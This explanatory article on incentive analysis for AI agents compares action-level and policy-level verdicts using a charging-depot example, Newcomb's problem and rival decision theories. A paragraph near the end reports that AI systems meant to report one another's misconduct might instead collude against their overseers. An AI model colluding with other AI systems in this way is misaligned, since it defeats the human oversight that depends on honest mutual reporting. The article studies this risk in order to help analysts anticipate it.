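| Decide whether to refit a model | the fitted model, after which the agent retrains | refitted in one case, frozen in the other |
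| Attribute an outcome to one action | that action, by do(D = d) | frozen |

Auditors want to know whether a particular model reacts to an attribute. They set the attribute, let its ordinary consequences follow (a different race may mean a different high school), and compare the outputs, much as in a test of counterfactual fairness. The policy-level verdict could mislead them. It rules out a response incentive on the profile for the app that copies users' profiles, so an auditor who relied on it would clear an app that treats people according to their profiles. The frozen incentive verdict can't replace testing the model either, because it describes optimal policies and the model's policy may not be optimal. For example, GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys with no incentive to do so.

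To predict what training will produce, an analyst has to use the verdict that matches the comparison made in training, which includes any choices people make. A policy gradient algorithm that holds the forecast fixed within each batch moves the depot's controller towards evening charging, so an analyst who relied on the policy-level verdict would wrongly predict night charging. But suppose the company trains twenty controllers for twenty depots, runs each for a year with its own forecaster, and copies the one that earns most. If training stopped early on one controller while it still charged mostly at night, that controller will earn the most and be copied. The action-level verdict would then give the wrong prediction, because the company compared policies after the algorithm had compared actions.

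The decision whether to refit a model needs its own calculation, because the effect of a refit depends on which logs go into it. Suppose the company whose click model was fitted to a calm feed has just run a trial in which half of all posts were polarising. With the old click model, the retrained recommender would keep showing calm posts, but a refit to the trial's logs would switch it to polarising ones. An analyst who looked only at the frozen verdict would see calm posts ahead by 0.1 and treat the refit as routine maintenance. An analyst who looked only at the policy-level verdict would see "always polarising" ahead of "always calm" by 0.2 and might expect any refit to cause the switch, but a refit to the logs of an all-calm feed would have changed nothing.

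Attributing an outcome to a particular choice requires the action-level comparison. Suppose the depot charged on Tuesday evening, paid the high tariff and earned 1 unit. Had it charged that night instead, it would have earned 0, so Tuesday's choice gained 1. An analyst who used the policy-level figures, 3 against 1, would blame Tuesday's choice for a loss of 2. The charging rule caused that loss by raising the tariff. But if the supplier sets the tariff by when the depot charged on most of the last 30 days, no single evening in a month of evening charging changed the tariff, and only the rule as a whole can account for the loss.

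### Newcomb's problem in a mechanised graph

The philosophical dispute centres on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In a common version, the agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

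In a mechanised graph, the agent's decision D and the prediction P both affect the payoff U. The agent's policy Π determines D and also influences P, because the predictor studies what kind of agent it faces. No arrow runs between D and P. MacDermott and colleagues use this graph to define three decision theories by the operation each performs on it.

Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision. Its followers ask what they would expect to earn on learning that they had taken a given action, E[U | D = d]. Taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing policy, and so of a full box:

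E[U | D = one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E[U | D = both boxes] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from Π to D, so the action no longer carries any information about the prediction. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, then

E[U | do(D = one box)] = 1,000,000q

E[U | do(D = both boxes)] = 1,000,000q + 1,000

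Both boxes are better by 1,000 whatever q is, just as evening charging is better by 1 whatever the forecast.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory as a replacement for both causal and evidential decision theory. It intervenes on the policy, Π. The prediction is downstream of Π, so the expected payoff is 990,000 under do(Π = one box) and 11,000 under do(Π = both boxes). These match the evidential figures, but here the policy causes the box to be full rather than only being evidence that it is.

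The two calculations give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, the evidential calculation would give $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, so a simple evidential agent abstains, though some versions of evidential decision theory avoid this result. But neither an action nor a policy can change who has the lesion, so causal and functional agents both smoke and are better off by $1,000. The same mistake is possible with the depot, because a tariff can correlate with depots' charging habits across the country even if the supplier doesn't fit it to them.

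#### Which theory matches a policy-level intervention

Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in two ways, and incentive analysis needs only the first. It chooses a whole rule without updating on what the agent has observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless. It also uses a logical notion of causation, under which changing a program's output changes the output of every copy of that program. Updateless causal decision theory chooses a rule in the same updateless way but uses ordinary physical causation.

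Two more problems show the difference. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor fills the second if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact copy choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

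| Theory | Quantity it maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D and the observations] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | E[U given do(D) and the observations] | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless causal | E[U given do(Π)], physical causation | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | E[U given do(Π)], logical causation | one box | one box | cooperate |

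A policy-level intervention in incentive analysis is the updateless causal calculation. The supplier fits its forecaster to the depot's logs through a physical process, so the analyst can find the effect of a new policy by installing it and waiting. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to discover logical effects by experiment, but an analyst rarely needs them. For example, if a company runs the same weights on two robots, retraining physically changes both.

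### The case for varying the action

By the time the agent chooses, the box is full or empty and the tariff is high or low. Taking only one box forgoes $1,000 in either case.

The statistician Radford Neal thinks the debate remains unsettled because people haven't considered the problem in concrete terms. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he points out that the predictor needn't be magical, or even very accurate. The evidential calculation favours one box when 1,000,000(2R − 1) exceeds 1,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy, which happens when R is above 50.05%. A predictor could be that accurate using ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories. Neal argues that with such a mundane mechanism, it should be clear that the chooser can't affect what is in the box and should take both.

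Neal makes an exception for nearly perfect prediction, which he thinks is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, a chooser then can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. Suppose the chooser gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about how much the real participant receives. Choosing one box adds $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and costs $1,000 otherwise, so a causal decision theorist takes one box. The supplier's forecaster summarises logs instead of simulating thoughts, so this exception doesn't apply. By Neal's reasoning, the depot should charge in the evening on any day when the tariff is already set.

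The depot differs from Newcomb's problem in one respect. Neal stipulates that participants have no reason to influence future predictions about them, but the depot charges its vans every day and logs each day's charging. Newcomb's problem models a single day at the depot when that day's effect on later forecasts is negligible.

### The case for varying the policy

Agents who choose policies end up richer, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider their main argument. For transparent Newcomb, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who would take both boxes expects $11,000, while one committed to taking one box when the second is full expects $990,010.

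Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent who would pay is rescued 99% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who wouldn't pay has an expected loss of $990,000. Yet once in the city, both causal and evidential agents see nothing to gain from paying.

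A causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to pay, or to take one box, if offered one before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it must also be rational to behave as though one had signed. Not everyone accepts the inference, but the premise applies to the depot. An engineer who installs a controller before the supplier refits is choosing a policy as an action, and that action causally affects the tariff. Causal and functional decision theorists would therefore both install the night controller. They disagree only about what an agent should do after the forecaster has settled, if it can deviate for one day unnoticed.

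### Criticisms and replies

Several criticisms of functional decision theory concern logical causation and don't affect policy-level incentive analysis. A functional decision theorist evaluates an alternative by supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If mathematicians' ordinary way of reasoning from such suppositions applied, a different recommendation would leave the opaque box in Newcomb's problem full, empty and holding a round square. Schwarz also describes a man who follows functional decision theory and knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Had the theory recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable. A causal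 decision theorist in his place would stay childless and be happier. An updateless causal decision theorist would do the same, because a man's policy has no physical effect on his father's.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is reversed in that country, and different algorithms if it isn't. Abram Demski, who defends a related updateless theory, admits in reply that defining suppositions about an algorithm's output is a grave difficulty. He suspects that causal decision theory faces it too, since physics is mathematical.

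MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. It might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theorists would apparently take both boxes in that case, even though the wish to justify one-boxing motivated their theory. But Demski isn't sure that one-boxing would be right there. The prediction clearly fails the test for a fitted variable, because the agent's nationality, and so the prediction, would have been the same if the agent had followed another policy all along. The action-level and policy-level verdicts therefore agree on taking both boxes.

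#### Acting on a rule after the facts are known

Other criticisms do apply to policy-level choice as a standard of rationality. In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer who almost always predicts correctly demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret, and the victim will never face this situation again. Refusing is the better policy because the blackmailer rarely targets people who would refuse. But this victim is already being blackmailed, and Schwarz finds it insane not to pay.

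In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She wrote a note saying that she predicted Right and that the bomb is in Left. A functional decision theorist takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which is that an agent who knows for certain the outcome of each option should take the better one.

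Demski answers that the rule should be judged by the odds before the prediction. An agent whose rule is to take Left, with or without a note, meets a bomb with probability 10^−24, while one whose rule is to take Right nearly always pays $100. The rule of taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. On this view, the agent who sees the bomb made an excellent bet and lost. Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw when the predictor ran its simulation. If it saw no bomb, the prediction depends only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it looks safe and Right when there is a bomb, and the disagreement disappears. An analyst also has to ask which situations any fitted variable was fitted to, since a supplier who fits a forecaster only to summer logs doesn't respond to how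 the depot charges in winter.

Whether one decision theory "does better" than another depends on how performance is measured. Yudkowsky and Soares count how often an agent's policy puts it in good situations. Schwarz prefers to compare agents in the same situation, however it arose, and by that measure the causal agent does better. In the depot's grid, Schwarz compares entries within a column, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare entries on the diagonal. Schwarz grants that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, and says he can't prove that his own measure is the right one. The statistician Arvid Sjölander objects more generally that authors rank decision theories without defining performance. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), he proposes measuring what would happen if somebody imposed a theory on a whole population, for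 instance through education. For a population of depots, the answer would still depend on whether suppliers refitted their forecasters during the experiment.

MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its causal consequences. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure recommends the best policy and the best policy takes the best action. MacAskill's separation suits incentive analysis well, whoever is right about rationality, because it means reporting both the action-level and policy-level verdicts and labelling them as such.

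### Whether the dispute affects predictions

A policy gradient algorithm would push the depot's controller towards evening charging even if a philosopher proved that taking both boxes is irrational, because its update rule contains no premise about rationality. The update rules of the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied contain no such premise either. An early study, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ran standard learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned whichever action had the highest expected reward, and the study concluded that what designers reward, and how, matters most for the agent's decision.

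Predictions of an agent's behavior depend on which decision theory the agent follows. MacDermott and colleagues observe that earlier incentive analysis assumed agents follow causal decision theory, and that agents following other theories will face different incentives. They mention safety proposals that rely on several AI systems to report one another's misconduct. If the systems reason as functional decision theorists do in the twin prisoner's dilemma, they may collude against their overseers instead. An analyst who assumed the causal theory would miss this. Language models make the problem harder, because a model could learn arguments for one-boxing from its training text and apply them when it plans. Philosophical arguments can't show whether a model does this, so analysts need experiments to find out.

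Designers have more freedom because they can choose the objective. Schwarz recommends leaving the decision theory alone and changing what the agent cares about. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent on causal grounds alone. For the depot, engineers could subtract 2 units from the controller's reward for every evening charge. Evening charging would then be worse than night charging by 1 unit on any given day, and even an algorithm that compares single actions would learn to charge at night. The engineers would have to work out the penalty from the policy-level verdict, because they could not tell from the action-level verdict that anything needed correcting.

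### What an incentive report should state

A report that says only "there is no incentive to influence the forecast" is impossible to check, because another analyst could draw the decision node differently and find the opposite. For the depot with the smoothly varying tariff, a usable report would contain these entries:

- **Decision node:** today's charging time for the action-level verdict, and the charging policy for the policy-level verdict. The incentive in question is an instrumental control incentive on the forecast.
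- **Fitted variables:** the forecast, which the supplier refits to the depot's logs after every training batch. Nothing else outside the depot depends on its policy.
- **Frozen or refitted:** frozen at the forecaster fitted to "always evening" for the action-level verdict, and fully refitted to each policy for the policy-level verdict.
- **Action-level verdict:** no control incentive. Evening charging earns 1 and night charging earns 0.
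- **Policy-level verdict:** a control incentive is present. "Always night" earns 3 and "always evening" earns 1. The ranking reverses if the forecast follows the policy less than a third of the way.
- **Which verdict training bears out:** the action-level one, because the controller learns by policy gradient and every day in a batch has the same forecast. This would change if the company began choosing between finished controllers by their yearly earnings.

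When nothing is fitted to the agent's behaviour, the report can be much shorter. For the mouse on the ice, it would state that the decision node is the choice of direction, no variables are fitted, and the mouse has a control incentive on its position at both levels.
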